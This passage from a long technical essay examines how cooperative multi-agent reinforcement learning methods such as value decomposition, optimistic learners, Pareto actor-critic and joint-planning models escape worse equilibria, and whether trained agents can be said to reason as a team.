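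The agents may take a very long time to reach their long-run behavior. In the climbing game, if only one agent changes its action at a time, the pair must pass through an outcome worth 0 or less to get from the outcome worth 7 to the one worth 11. The mistakes that take the pair there become exponentially rarer as β increases.

Garrido-Merchán regards the usual remedies, which make agents more optimistic about their partners, as ways to select an equilibrium and not as improvements in learning. That is a fair description for the climbing game, because the agents' estimates are accurate. A is the best reply to a random partner, and more data about random partners would confirm it.

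### Current algorithms

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still show current algorithms stopping at a worse equilibrium, mostly in test games that researchers chose to provoke this failure. The results don't give a failure rate for ordinary tasks, where the best joint policy is often unknown.

*QSIM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the climbing game and reports that many algorithms fail to settle on the outcome worth 11 or get stuck at safer ones. It calls the outcome worth 5 a local optimum, although the column agent can improve on it by switching to Y. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also reports the problem in a task with movement. On a small grid with two agents, learners that maximized their average reward often ended up at the worse equilibrium.

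*ACPO* (Matsunaga, Na and colleagues, 2026) tested the basic procedures behind two standard algorithms, MAPPO and HAPPO. Agents update independently in the first and take turns updating in the second. In the test game, each agent chooses A, B or C. The shared reward is 5 if both choose A, 10 if both choose B, 20 if both choose C, and -20 if their choices differ. When both agents started by choosing A with probability 0.6, both procedures ended at a reward of 5. A related method that also rewards agents for keeping their choices random ended at 5 with one setting and at 20 with another.

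The two basic procedures can reach 20 when each agent starts with a probability of 1/3 on every action, so Matsunaga and colleagues go too far in writing that the agents must start with a high probability of choosing C. From that start, C averages −6.67, B averages −10 and A averages −11.67, so both agents move towards C. If each agent instead starts with 0.6 on A and 0.2 on each of the others, A averages −5 and C averages −12, so they move towards A. The result therefore depends on the starting probabilities, as it does in Hi-Lo. In the climbing game, by contrast, agents that start with equal probabilities are led to the wrong equilibrium.

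## Training methods that search for the best joint action

Independent learners with a shared reward can get stuck because each compares only its own actions. A designer can keep the reward and change what the learning algorithm compares. Many such methods use centralized training with decentralized execution, in which agents share information during training but afterwards each acts only on its own observations (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022, *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). During training, a central program can therefore estimate the value of joint actions, meaning combinations of one action for each agent.

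The program can't simply try every joint action, because ten agents with four actions each have more than a million. Agents that share information during training can still miss the best one. In MAPPO, a standard algorithm from the previous section, the agents train with a common estimate of how good each situation is, but each adjusts its own actions to what its partners currently do. Christianos and colleagues found that MAPPO missed the best outcome in the climbing game.

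### Values for the group and values for each agent

Value decomposition is a way to search through joint actions without listing them. The program learns a value Q_tot for each joint action, which estimates the group's future reward. It builds Q_tot out of smaller values, Q₁ to Qₙ, that each agent keeps for its own actions. These have to satisfy the individual-global-max (IGM) condition:

argmax Q_tot(a₁, …, aₙ) = (argmax Q₁(a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(aₙ))

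Here argmax means the action, or joint action, with the highest value. The left side is the joint action a central controller would choose. The right side is the joint action that results if each agent chooses the action it values most. Garrido-Merchán points out that when the two sides agree, the agents can choose the controller's joint action without communicating with each other.

The procedure has much in common with team reasoning:

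| Step | Team reasoning | Value decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the combinations | Each member uses the team utility | The program learns Q_tot from the shared reward |
| Find the best one | Each member compares whole combinations | The program combines the agents' highest-valued actions |
| Identify one's part | Each member reads it off the best combination | It is the agent's own highest-valued action |
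| Act | Each member does her part | Each agent takes that action |

A team reasoner finds the best combination of actions and then works out her part in it, whereas in value decomposition each agent picks its own best action and the best combination results from those choices. Both procedures have trouble when several combinations tie for best. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026) therefore adds the condition "with consistent tie-breaking" to its claim that agents recover the best joint action.

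The simplest way to satisfy the condition is to make Q_tot a sum, as in the value-decomposition networks (VDN) that Peter Sunehag and colleagues introduced in 2017. A sum is largest when each of its terms is largest. *QMIX* (2018) introduced a more flexible method of the same name. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) gives both formulas, which for a single situation are:

VDN: Q_tot = Q₁ + … + Qₙ

QMIX: Q_tot = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ), where f never falls when one of the Qs rises

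QMIX requires f to be monotonic, which still excludes Hi-Lo. If the column agent values High above Low, Q_tot must be at least as large for High as for Low whatever the row agent does. But in Hi-Lo, Low is the better reply to Low. Monotonicity in effect replaces the game with one in which each agent has an action that is never worse than its others, and this removes the coordination problem.

The agents may still choose well. If training samples all four outcomes of Hi-Lo equally often, the closest monotonic fit gives joint High its true value of 2 and each of the other outcomes 1/3, so both agents choose High. Garrido-Merchán gives a similar example in which the shared reward is 8 if both agents choose the first action, 0 if both choose the second, and −12 if they differ. The best additive fit is wrong by 8 for every outcome, and more data can't correct these errors. But it still gives the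 best outcome the highest value, so the agents choose that outcome.

### A decomposition that picks the wrong cell

In the climbing game the errors do change the choice. Suppose training samples all nine outcomes equally often and fits Q_tot as a sum. The closest fit, by squared error, is:

| Fitted values | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.4 | 8.8 |
| B | −10.6 | −9.9 | −2.6 |
| C | −9.2 | −8.6 | −1.2 |

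The highest fitted value is in the first row and third column, where the true reward is 5. The best joint action, C and X, has a true reward of 11 but a fitted value of −9.2. The IGM condition still holds, since each agent's highest-valued action is its part of the joint action with the highest Q_tot. The condition only relates the agents' values to Q_tot, so it can hold even when Q_tot is wrong, as it is here.

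Independent learners that start from random play also move first toward the joint action that an additive fit selects. When the agents explore independently of each other, an additive fit ranks each agent's actions by their average reward against its partner's actions, and an independent learner makes the same comparison. A central program that fits a value to every joint action can therefore reproduce best-reply reasoning.

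### What QMIX's successors change

Later methods try to represent more games or to fit the important outcomes more accurately. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why these methods can still settle on a joint action that is not the best. The paper calls a joint action a stable point if agents who currently choose it would still choose it after the values are refitted.

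- **Weighted QMIX** keeps the monotonic function but gives less weight to errors on joint actions that seem worse than the current choice. In some games the best joint action is not a stable point, however small that weight is.
- **QPLEX** uses a more expressive decomposition that still satisfies the IGM condition. The best joint action is stable, but worse ones can be too, so the result depends on where training starts.
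- **ResQ** adds a correction that can only lower the values of joint actions other than the current choice. The best joint action is the only stable point, but only weakly, because other fits are equally good and some of them lead away from it. Training can therefore find the best joint action and lose it again.

Tao and colleagues instead train in rounds. After each round, they measure every reward by how much it improves on the last choice, and they count anything worse as zero. We can see why this helps by applying it to the additive fit. After the agents settle on the outcome worth 5, the climbing game becomes:

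| Improvement on 5 | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0 |

With the penalties of −30 gone, row C and column X now have the highest averages, so the same additive fit selects the outcome worth 11. Tao and colleagues report that their method outperforms existing ones in one-step games, a predator-prey task and StarCraft battles.

*Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) removes QMIX's monotonicity restriction. In matrix games, neither the original nor the unrestricted version learned the best joint action with uniformly random exploration, but the unrestricted version reliably found it when exploration stayed close to the current choice.

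They also offer a proof that training escapes from any solution that fits all the rewards perfectly but leads the agents to a worse joint action. The proof is doubtful because training minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors, which can't be less than zero, so a perfect fit is already a minimum and training can't reduce the error by moving away from it. The proof also assumes that if a joint action isn't the best, some agent can improve on it by switching alone, which is false at joint Low in Hi-Lo. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the proof is.

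More expressive decompositions don't always do better in larger tasks. Li and colleagues tested several methods in StarCraft battles in which each agent controls one unit. The table shows the median percentage of battles won at the end of training, across five runs.

| Method | 8 units against 9, all marines | 10 units against 12, mixed | 8 units against 9, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 91.5 | 3.1 | 23.1 |
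| QMIX | 69.4 | 38.3 | 15.0 |
| Weighted QMIX, better version | 64.8 | 49.8 | 41.9 |
| QPLEX | 78.3 | 4.2 | 56.5 |
| QMIX with Li and colleagues' change | 96.6 | 75.6 | 57.1 |

The plain sum beat QMIX and its two successors in the marine battle and did worst in the larger mixed one. Li and colleagues' method leaves the decomposition unchanged but averages over joint actions in which one agent departs from the current best, which corrects a tendency to overestimate values. The large gains suggest that much of the difficulty in these battles is in estimating values accurately. They give little evidence of whether the agents can escape a worse equilibrium, and Christianos and colleagues note that, unlike the climbing game, the two StarCraft battles they used don't combine high rewards with high risks.

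### Valuing an action by its best result

Independent learners can also aim for the best joint action without a central program. In 2000, Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller proposed that each agent value an action by the best result it has ever led to and ignore anything worse. This makes sense if the bad results came from a partner that was still exploring. Once the agents have tried every combination in the climbing game, C and X are both worth 11 and each agent's other actions are worth at most 7, so both agents choose their part of the best joint action.

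An agent that follows this rule mistakes bad luck for a partner's error. Suppose one action always yields a reward of 5, while another yields 10 or −10 with equal probability whatever the partner does. An agent that remembers only the best result from each action will choose the second action, although its average reward is 0.

Later methods are more moderate. Hysteretic learning, introduced by Laetitia Matignon and colleagues in 2007, lowers an agent's estimates more slowly after bad results than it raises them after good ones. Lenient learning, introduced by Liviu Panait and colleagues in 2006, makes an agent overlook some of the low rewards its partners cause, and later versions reduce this leniency as training goes on.

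Zhang and colleagues give optimism of this kind a mathematical basis by treating it as a preference for risk. In a one-step game, their method ranks an agent's actions by:

(1/β) × log(average of e^(βr))

The average is over the partner's current behaviour, r is the reward, and β is the degree of optimism. When β is close to 0, the formula gives roughly the ordinary average reward, and as β grows, its value approaches the best possible reward. The table shows the values for the climbing game with a partner who chooses at random.

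| How the agent values an action | A | B | C | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 3.7 | −7.7 | −6.3 | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 |
| Optimistic, β = 0.2 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Best result | 6 | 7 | 11 | 11 | 7 | 5 |

Even this modest optimism makes C and X the most attractive actions. The row agent prefers C to A once β exceeds about 0.125.

This kind of optimism changes where agents are likely to end up, but it doesn't remove the worse equilibria. Zhang and colleagues prove that when agents don't randomize, the points where learning can stop are exactly the Nash equilibria. If both agents have settled on the outcome worth 7 and no longer explore, C yields −30 every time, so its optimistic average is also −30. Lauer and Riedmiller's agents, however, would remember a payoff of 11 if they had ever received it.

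In Zhang and colleagues' grid task, ordinary learners often ended at a worse equilibrium, while optimistic learners spent most of their time at the best one. The gains were small when two agents had to balance a ball on a table. The best optimistic setting scored 169.2, against 167.9 for hysteretic learning and 167.1 for ordinary learners, and scores varied between runs by about as much. The version that agents can learn from their own experience also assumes that chance plays no part in the results of their actions, so it doesn't have to separate bad luck from a partner's mistakes.

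### The same formula as participatory motivation

Lauer and Riedmiller's rule is a special case of Duijf's participatory utility. If γ, the weight on a player's own material payoff, is 0 and δ, the weight on participation, is 1, the formula becomes:

value of an action = the highest shared reward that any partner action allows

Duijf's theorem about games with a single best plan therefore applies to these agents too. The learning rule also weakens Colman's complaint that the motive is psychologically odd, at least for artificial agents. An agent can value actions this way just by treating its partner's present mistakes as temporary, without caring about taking part in a plan.

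The match extends to the problem of ties. Christianos and colleagues tested the penalty game, in which both agents receive the reward in the cell:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 0 | −100 |

Each agent can get 10 from either A or C, so both actions have the same value under either formula. If the agents break the tie at random, they receive 10 half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −45. Team reasoners who had no way to agree on who chooses A would both choose B and receive 2.

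The agents need a further rule, such as one under which each could change its action only when it receives a higher reward than any before. Because they share the reward, the first reward of 10 would lead both to keep the actions that produced it. Duijf's formula contains no such rule, and a player who chooses only once has no past success to repeat.

### Assuming that partners will do their part

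Christianos and colleagues use the same maximum in their Pareto actor-critic. An actor-critic method trains a policy (the actor) together with an estimate of values (the critic). Here the critic estimates the value of joint actions, and each agent updates its policy assuming that the other agents will choose whatever is best for it. The method is for games in which all agents have the same favourite outcome, even if their rewards otherwise differ.

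The Stag Hunt is such a game. If each agent gets 4 when both hunt stag, 3 for hunting rabbit, and 0 for hunting stag alone, an ordinary learner facing a random partner moves towards rabbit. Under Pareto actor-critic, stag is worth 4 and rabbit 3, so the agent moves towards stag. The agents reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium while each learns only from its own reward.

This kind of optimism wouldn't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates. In Dilemma A, an agent that expected its partner to choose the action that was best for the agent would value cooperating at 3 and defecting at 5. If the agents pooled their rewards, these values would be 6 and 5, and both would cooperate. The dilemma therefore requires both a shared goal and an assumption that partners will do their part, since these solve different problems.

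Christianos and colleagues trained agents on all 21 structurally distinct two-player, two-action games with a common favourite outcome and strictly ranked payoffs. Pareto actor-critic reached the best equilibrium in every run. Two ordinary methods did not consistently solve three of the games, all of which resemble the Stag Hunt. Fifteen of the 21 games have only one equilibrium, so the test is less demanding than the number of games suggests.

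Pareto actor-critic was also the only method to reach a best outcome in the penalty game and in both the two-agent and three-agent climbing games. Christianos and colleagues credit its gradually changing policy for its success in the penalty game. But the values it learns from are the same for both tied actions, so something else in the training must break the tie. The results also come from only five runs per game.

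The method has two practical drawbacks. First, an agent that assumes ideal partners overestimates its future rewards. This lowered performance in a foraging task until the researchers included several steps of real rewards in each estimate before assuming ideal partners. Second, the agent must check all of its partners' joint actions to find the best one. An approximation that adds up values for pairs of agents can handle larger groups, but it converged to a worse equilibrium in the three-agent climbing game, probably because values for pairs can't represent a reward that depends on all three agents.

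### Who does the group's reasoning?

Value decomposition could reasonably be called an agency transformation. The agents have the same shared reward as independent learners, but the program searches for the best combination of actions for the group. In this it resembles the director in Bacharach's model. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) similarly compares the part of QMIX that combines the agents' values to "a manager that coordinates learning".

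The search for the best joint action happens only during training. Once deployed, each agent uses its observations to choose whichever of its own actions has the highest value. It doesn't compare joint actions or work out what the group should do. These agents are more like employees following instructions than Bacharach's team reasoners, who each work out the best joint action for themselves.

Hi-Lo makes this objection stronger. Value decomposition and independent learning from a random start can both produce agents that value High above Low. If the resulting agents are identical, the two pairs differ only in how they acquired the same habit, so one pair can't be reasoning as a team while the other isn't.

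I-mode and we-mode are poor labels for deployed agents that were trained by value decomposition. It is more accurate to say that the training procedure searched on the group's behalf. Someone who agrees with Hofmeyr and Ross that people can act for a group by reflex might reply that these agents do the same because of how they were trained. A defender who has practised the offside trap for years runs forward without working out the plan, and she is still acting for her team. But she knows that she has teammates and could work out the plan again if the situation changed, and value decomposition does not require an agent to be able to do this.

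Optimistic learners don't have a central trainer, so each agent optimizes separately. Each compares only its own actions, using values calculated on the assumption that its partner will help. Colman's objection that Duijf's players haven't changed the unit of agency therefore applies to optimistic learners as well.

The best candidate for team reasoning is Friend Q-learning, which Michael Littman proposed in 2001. Christianos and colleagues built a version of it with neural networks. Each deployed agent has its own estimate of the value of every joint action. When it acts, it finds the joint action with the highest estimated value and does its part, assuming the others will do theirs. This procedure is very close to Bacharach's do-it-yourself direction, and the search happens inside the agent.

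Friend Q-learning also fails where basic team reasoning does, in games with more than one best outcome. The agents reached the best outcome in the climbing game, which has only one, but in the penalty game they sometimes aimed for different best outcomes and received −100. Friend Q-learning also assumes that an agent's partner identifies with the group, whereas a team reasoner needs some reason to think so. A Friend Q-learning agent would therefore keep hunting stag with a partner that always hunts rabbit.

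## Tests of whether trained agents reason as a group

A Friend Q-learning agent searches for the best joint action whenever it acts, but an agent that has learned a habit may make the same choice in a familiar game. To tell them apart, experimenters need situations in which a habit or a prosocial reward would lead to different behaviour from that search.

### What a team reasoner should be able to do

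A team reasoner works out its part from the payoffs, which leads to four predictions:

1. It finds its part in the best joint action in a game it has never played, as long as it knows the payoffs.
2. It coordinates at once with a team reasoner that trained separately, as long as exactly one plan is best.
3. It changes its part when the team's payoffs change, without waiting to see its partner change.
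4. It may choose a different plan when it learns that its partner might not take part.

Hi-Lo is a poor choice for the first test, because independent learners that start from random play also choose High. The climbing game is better, because the best replies to a random partner are A and Z, while the best joint action is C and X. The test can't be used on agents that learn about payoffs only by playing, because it requires an agent to have a description of the game or a model of its environment.

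The climbing game also works for the third test. Suppose two agents have settled on C and X, which has a payoff of 11, and then learn that this payoff has dropped to 5. The best joint action is now B and Y, with a payoff of 7, so two team reasoners would switch to it together. An agent that expects its partner to carry on as before should keep its current action, because switching alone yields 0 or −30.

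In the fourth test, each player in Dilemma B has a 40 per cent chance of following the group's reasoning and otherwise defects. A team that cares about the average payoff should plan to defect. Benefactors, who share the team's goal but reason individually, can settle on cooperation. Duijf's purely participatory player, who values each action by the best result it allows, passes the third test but cooperates in the fourth no matter how unlikely her partner is to follow the group's reasoning.

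Programmers can write team reasoning as an explicit rule. In *Solving social dilemmas by reasoning about expectations*, Sengupta, Cranefield and Pitt (2021) propose a rule for software agents under which everyone expects an agent to take an action if it is optimal for the agent's role in the team's game. They describe this as planned work, and the agents in their simulation instead formed their expectations from Nash equilibria.

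### Pairing agents that trained apart

The second prediction is the easiest to test on ordinary learning agents. In cross-play, experimenters train several pairs separately and then swap partners. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of doing well with a new partner without practicing together first.

Agents that do well together in training can fail with new partners. In the penalty game, a pair gets 10 if one agent chooses A and the other C, but −100 if both choose A. Suppose the row agent learns A in one training run and C in another, while its partner learns the opposite action each time. Both pairs score 10. If we put the first row agent with the second column agent, both choose A and get −100. Each agent was competent, so its earlier success must have depended on a private convention, meaning something its own pair had settled on that the game does not dictate. In longer tasks, an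 agent may also fail because a new partner leads it into situations it never met in training, but this too means that it had adapted to one partner's habits.

In 2019 Micah Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained with copies of themselves in Overcooked, a game in which cooks share a kitchen, did worse when they played with people. In 2020 Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed a training method called other-play and tested it in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. The method randomly relabels whatever is interchangeable in the game, so a convention that depends on arbitrary labels no longer helps.

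Hu and colleagues illustrated other-play with a game of ten levers. Two players get 1 each if they pull the same one of nine levers, 0.9 each if they both pull the tenth, and nothing otherwise. Ordinary training settles on one of the nine, so agents from different runs rarely match. Other-play settles on the tenth, as team reasoners do in Karpus and Gold's similar game. But the designer has to supply the list of interchangeable labels, and the search for a plan that still works when those labels are swapped happens during training, so the finished agent may simply have a habit of pulling the tenth lever.

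Success in cross-play is weak evidence of group reasoning, because agents from different training runs will also coordinate if every run leads to the same habit. The agents in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) are averse to risk and respond smoothly to payoffs instead of always choosing the best action. When both tendencies are strong enough, the game has only one equilibrium, so separately trained agents can only settle on that one. Gonzales and colleagues report more robust cross-play than with methods based on Nash equilibria, although each agent still optimizes individually.

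### Training for a worse partner

Another way to prepare an agent for strangers is to make it pessimistic about its partner. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, give each agent an adversary during training. The adversary plays the partner's part and tries to lower the agent's reward, but pays a penalty for straying from what the partner actually does. In a one-step game, this amounts to valuing an action by:

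−(1/τ) × log(average of e^(−τu))

Here u is the agent's utility, the average is over the partner's behaviour, and τ is the degree of risk aversion. This is the formula for optimistic learning with the sign of β reversed, so these agents give extra weight to their partner's harmful actions instead of the helpful ones.

Qu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a game in which both players get 1 if at least one of them works, and working costs 0.4:

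| | Work | Rest |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 1 |
| Rest | 1, 0.6 | 0, 0 |

If neither player randomizes, one works and the other rests in equilibrium. In cross-play, two workers get 0.6 each and two resters get nothing. A risk-averse agent avoids relying on its partner, so it works more often. With enough risk aversion, the equilibria in which only one player works disappear.

Resting, which Qu and colleagues call free-riding, can benefit the pair, because the players get 1.6 between them if exactly one works and 1.2 if both do. Team reasoners who could agree on roles would have one work and the other rest. If they couldn't tell their roles apart, the best common plan would be for each to work with a probability of 0.8, for an expected total of 1.28. Risk-averse agents may end up close to this plan because they fear being let down, without considering what is best for the pair.

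In the larger experiments, risk aversion made agents perform better with agents they hadn't trained with. In a simplified Overcooked, agents shared a reward for putting onions in a pot but were penalized individually for moving and colliding. When ordinary independent learners trained together, one agent always ended up doing the work. Risk-averse agents both contributed, scored higher, and maintained their performance with new partners. In Tag, where two chasers share a reward for catching a runner, risk-averse agents scored slightly lower in training, but their scores fell much less when the partner or the runner changed. Their performance was also steadier in a small four-player version of Hanabi.

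Pessimism is a disadvantage in games where the best plan requires trust. A risk-averse agent comparing the two actions in Hi-Lo prefers High only if it thinks its partner will choose High with probability above 1/(2 + e^(−τ)). This threshold rises from 1/3 towards 1/2 as the agent's risk aversion, τ, increases. Both agents choosing Low also remains an equilibrium. An agent can therefore become more reliable with strangers but less likely to find the team's best plan.

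### Language models that train together

Qu and colleagues also trained small language models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, to solve school mathematics problems in pairs. Each model first answered alone, then read both answers and revised its own in each of two further rounds. A pair succeeded only if both final answers were right.

In cross-play between models of different sizes, risk-averse training led to more problems being solved than ordinary independent training in all six pairings. The smallest gain was from 60.5 to 62.2 per cent of problems, and the largest was from 71.1 to 84.8 per cent. The trained models also did better with an untrained partner from another developer. For instance, the 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 58.7 to 67.1 per cent.

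These results provide little evidence about joint planning. Both models are given the same problem, and each helps the pair most by giving the right answer, whatever the other answers. A model that has learned to check its partner's reasoning and ignore bad arguments will do well without reasoning about what the pair should do. Qu and colleagues report evidence that the gains come mainly from better collaboration rather than better individual reasoning, but resisting a misleading partner would count as better collaboration in this task. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

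A division of labour wouldn't be decisive evidence either. Biologists once took complementary roles in hunting, such as chasing prey and blocking its escape, as a sign of advanced cognition. *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* notes that this belief has been challenged because some birds hunt this way too. Similarly, two language models that have learned to act as writer and checker may each be following a role that earned rewards in training.

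Language models are nonetheless well suited to the first and third tests, because they can read a description of a new game. An experimenter could train two pairs separately on shared rewards, swap partners, and give them the climbing game with new labels and changed payoffs. The new payoffs would need to be unfamiliar, since the models may have read about well-known games. The debate experiment included no such games, so it doesn't show whether the models would change their parts when the best joint action changed.

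### Programs that plan for the whole group

Some researchers build the group's viewpoint into the program, so they don't need to infer from behaviour whether the agent plans for the group. They still need to test how well this approach works.

*Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) cites Sugden's theory of team reasoning as a source for its joint-planning step. In this step, each agent imagines a single "team-agent" that controls every member, finds the joint plan with the highest total reward, and carries out its own part. The program can combine this step with another that computes an individual's best reply, for example by having one hunter make a best reply to the joint plan of two others.

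An observer can then infer the teams from the hunters' moves. The program starts with a probability for each possible team structure and uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of structures that make the observed moves more likely. Shum and colleagues asked 37 people to judge who was cooperating and predict the next moves in nine Stag Hunt scenes with three hunters. A hare was worth 1 point, and a stag gave 20 points to share among the hunters who caught it together. The program's judgements closely matched people's, often after a single move. Its predictions of the next moves correlated with theirs at more than 0.7, and a level-k model without joint planning did worse.

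This is evidence that people interpret others as members of teams. It doesn't show whether agents that plan this way coordinate well, because the program only observed other agents. Under its rule for ties, each agent in the penalty game would choose at random between A and C, so they could choose different actions.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, tested teams of two or three cooks that have to coordinate to prepare a dish without communicating. In the paper's method, Bayesian Delegation, each agent keeps a probability for every way of assigning the cooks to sub-tasks such as chopping a tomato. Assignments that the cooks can finish sooner start with higher probabilities, and the agent revises the probabilities after each move. It treats its own past moves as evidence in the same way as the other cooks' moves, as an outside observer would.

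The agent then acts on the most likely assignment. If that assignment gives the cooks different sub-tasks, it predicts the others' movements with a simple model and chooses its best response. If it shares a sub-task with another cook, it plans both cooks' movements as a central controller would and carries out its own part. It alternates between individual planning and something very close to team reasoning.

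Wang and colleagues compared it with versions that lacked some of its abilities, using nine combinations of kitchen and recipe and a limit of 100 steps. In each row below, all the cooks used the same method.

| Method | Steps, two cooks | Steps, three cooks | Sub-tasks completed, two cooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 98% |
| Same starting probabilities, never revised | 37.6 | 41.3 | 95% |
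| All assignments equally likely at first, then revised | 50.4 | 56.8 | 94% |
| Cooks never share a sub-task | 71.6 | 67.2 | 61% |
| Each cook does whatever it can finish fastest | 71.1 | 75.9 | 57% |

With two cooks, revising the probabilities saved only about two steps, while starting from a sensible ranking saved 15. The cooks coordinated mainly because each ranked the possible plans the same way, as team reasoners do. Revision mattered more with three cooks.

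The cooks had never trained together and planned from a model of the kitchen, so their cooperation comes closer to passing the first two tests than a habit could. However, the designers supplied the list of sub-tasks, and pairing two copies of one program is a weak test of cooperation between strangers. Pairings of different methods are more informative. A Bayesian Delegation cook paired with one that always chose its own fastest sub-task needed 58.9 steps, while two cooks of the latter kind needed 71.1.

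### The imagined "we"

Tied plans are a standing problem for team reasoning, and hunters who could chase any of four equally good prey face it directly. If three hunters each choose one at random, they all pick the same prey only one time in 16. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring an Imagined “We” in Human Collective Hunting*, propose that they can converge by watching one another. Each hunter imagines a single agent, "We", that controls all three, and repeats these steps:

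1. It draws a prey at random from its current probabilities for what "We" is pursuing.
2. It works out how all three hunters should move to catch that prey.
3. It makes its own move and expects the others to make theirs.
4. It observes everyone's moves and revises the probabilities.

The "we" exists only in the hunters' minds. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (2021) emphasizes that each hunter imagines its own version, so the versions can differ until the hunters' actions bring them into line. This resembles Petersson's suggestion that one person's intention can have a group's viewpoint.

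Tang and colleagues compared the imagined-"We" model with hunters that learned from a shared reward and had no representation of "We". Both types did well with one prey. As the number of prey grew, the reward-sharing teams stopped cooperating effectively, whereas people and the imagined-"We" hunters kept hunting together despite the extra choices. *Joint commitment in human cooperative hunting through an “Imagined We”* (2025) reports the same contrast across different numbers and speeds of prey. It also reports that the imagined-"We" hunters cooperated successfully with people. In a demonstration video for the paper, three reward-sharing hunters each chase a different prey and catch none.

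This comparison is useful because both kinds of hunter have an interest in the team's catch, but only one kind reasons about what the team is doing. However, the hunters differ in other ways. The imagined-"We" model is given the information that the team pursues one prey at a time, whereas the reward-sharing hunters have to learn this. Its plans for catching a given prey also come from a policy that agents learned through centralized training. A fairer comparison would use an individual reasoner that is also given the information that hunters should choose one prey, and that joins whichever chase its partners seem to prefer. If it did equally well, commitment to a single prey would explain the result without an imagined "We".

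Blomberg argues in *Intentional cooperation* that to cooperate intentionally, people must act as if to bring about the goal of a properly functioning single body, and that merely acting as if they were parts of a single agent is not enough. The hunting model arguably meets this condition, since each hunter plans for the whole team to catch its prey, but this planning is built into the model.

Other programs apply similar ideas to communication. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023), an assistant models itself and a person as one agent with a shared goal and a joint plan, then infers that goal from the person's instructions and both of their actions. *Interactive inference* (2022) uses no group planner. Each agent has its own beliefs about the joint goal and moves in ways that make its intentions easy to read. An agent that knows the goal will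 take a less efficient route to reveal it, so agents can converge on a goal without any of them modeling the group as a single agent.

### Partners who may not take part

None of these planners deals with doubtful partners quite as circumspect team reasoners do.

| Model | What the agent is unsure about | How it treats a partner outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Circumspect team reasoning | Whether each member will follow the plan | Chooses a plan that allows for the known chance |
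| Shum and colleagues | Who is on whose team | Assigns the partner to another team, or to none |
| Wang and colleagues | Who is doing which sub-task | Assumes the partner is doing some sub-task |
| Tang and colleagues | Which prey "We" is pursuing | Assumes the partner is cooperating |

Bacharach's theory does not explain how an agent arrives at the probability that her partner is on her team, but the approach of Shum and colleagues could supply it. Suppose a hunter thinks her partner is equally likely to be on her team or hunting alone. He then steps towards the stag, which a teammate would do 80 per cent of the time and a lone hunter 30 per cent. The probability that he is a teammate rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or about 73 per cent, and a second such step raises it to about 88 per cent. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, a hunter needs to be more than 75 per cent sure, so she should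 wait for the second step.

An older approach removes the doubt before anyone acts. In Milind Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), software agents exchange messages until they all mutually believe that they are committed to a goal. This mutual belief is close to the assurance that Sugden requires, and establishing it requires a communication channel that the agents trust.

Agents that do no group planning can also learn to cooperate less with defectors. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, trained agents that shared random amounts of reward and were unsure how much they shared. When tested with purely selfish rewards in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated with one another but defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Some also made this distinction after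 only watching a partner play others. This reciprocity never emerged when agents shared rewards equally and knew it.

Baker's agents adjust to their partners, but not as circumspect team reasoners would. In his game, cooperating lowers a player's reward by 2 and raises the partner's by 4, so a team that wants the largest total in a single round should cooperate even with a partner who is certain to defect. His agents learned to withhold cooperation from defectors, which protects them individually and can be beneficial when partners respond.

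A sharper test would vary the chance that an agent's partner will follow the group's plan, tell the agent that chance, and keep the payoffs and the partner's visible behaviour the same. None of the experiments described here does this. In Dilemma B, team reasoners who care about the average payoff and plan before knowing who will take part should switch from defection to cooperation when the chance rises above two thirds. They should do so on the first attempt, without having seen either plan fail.
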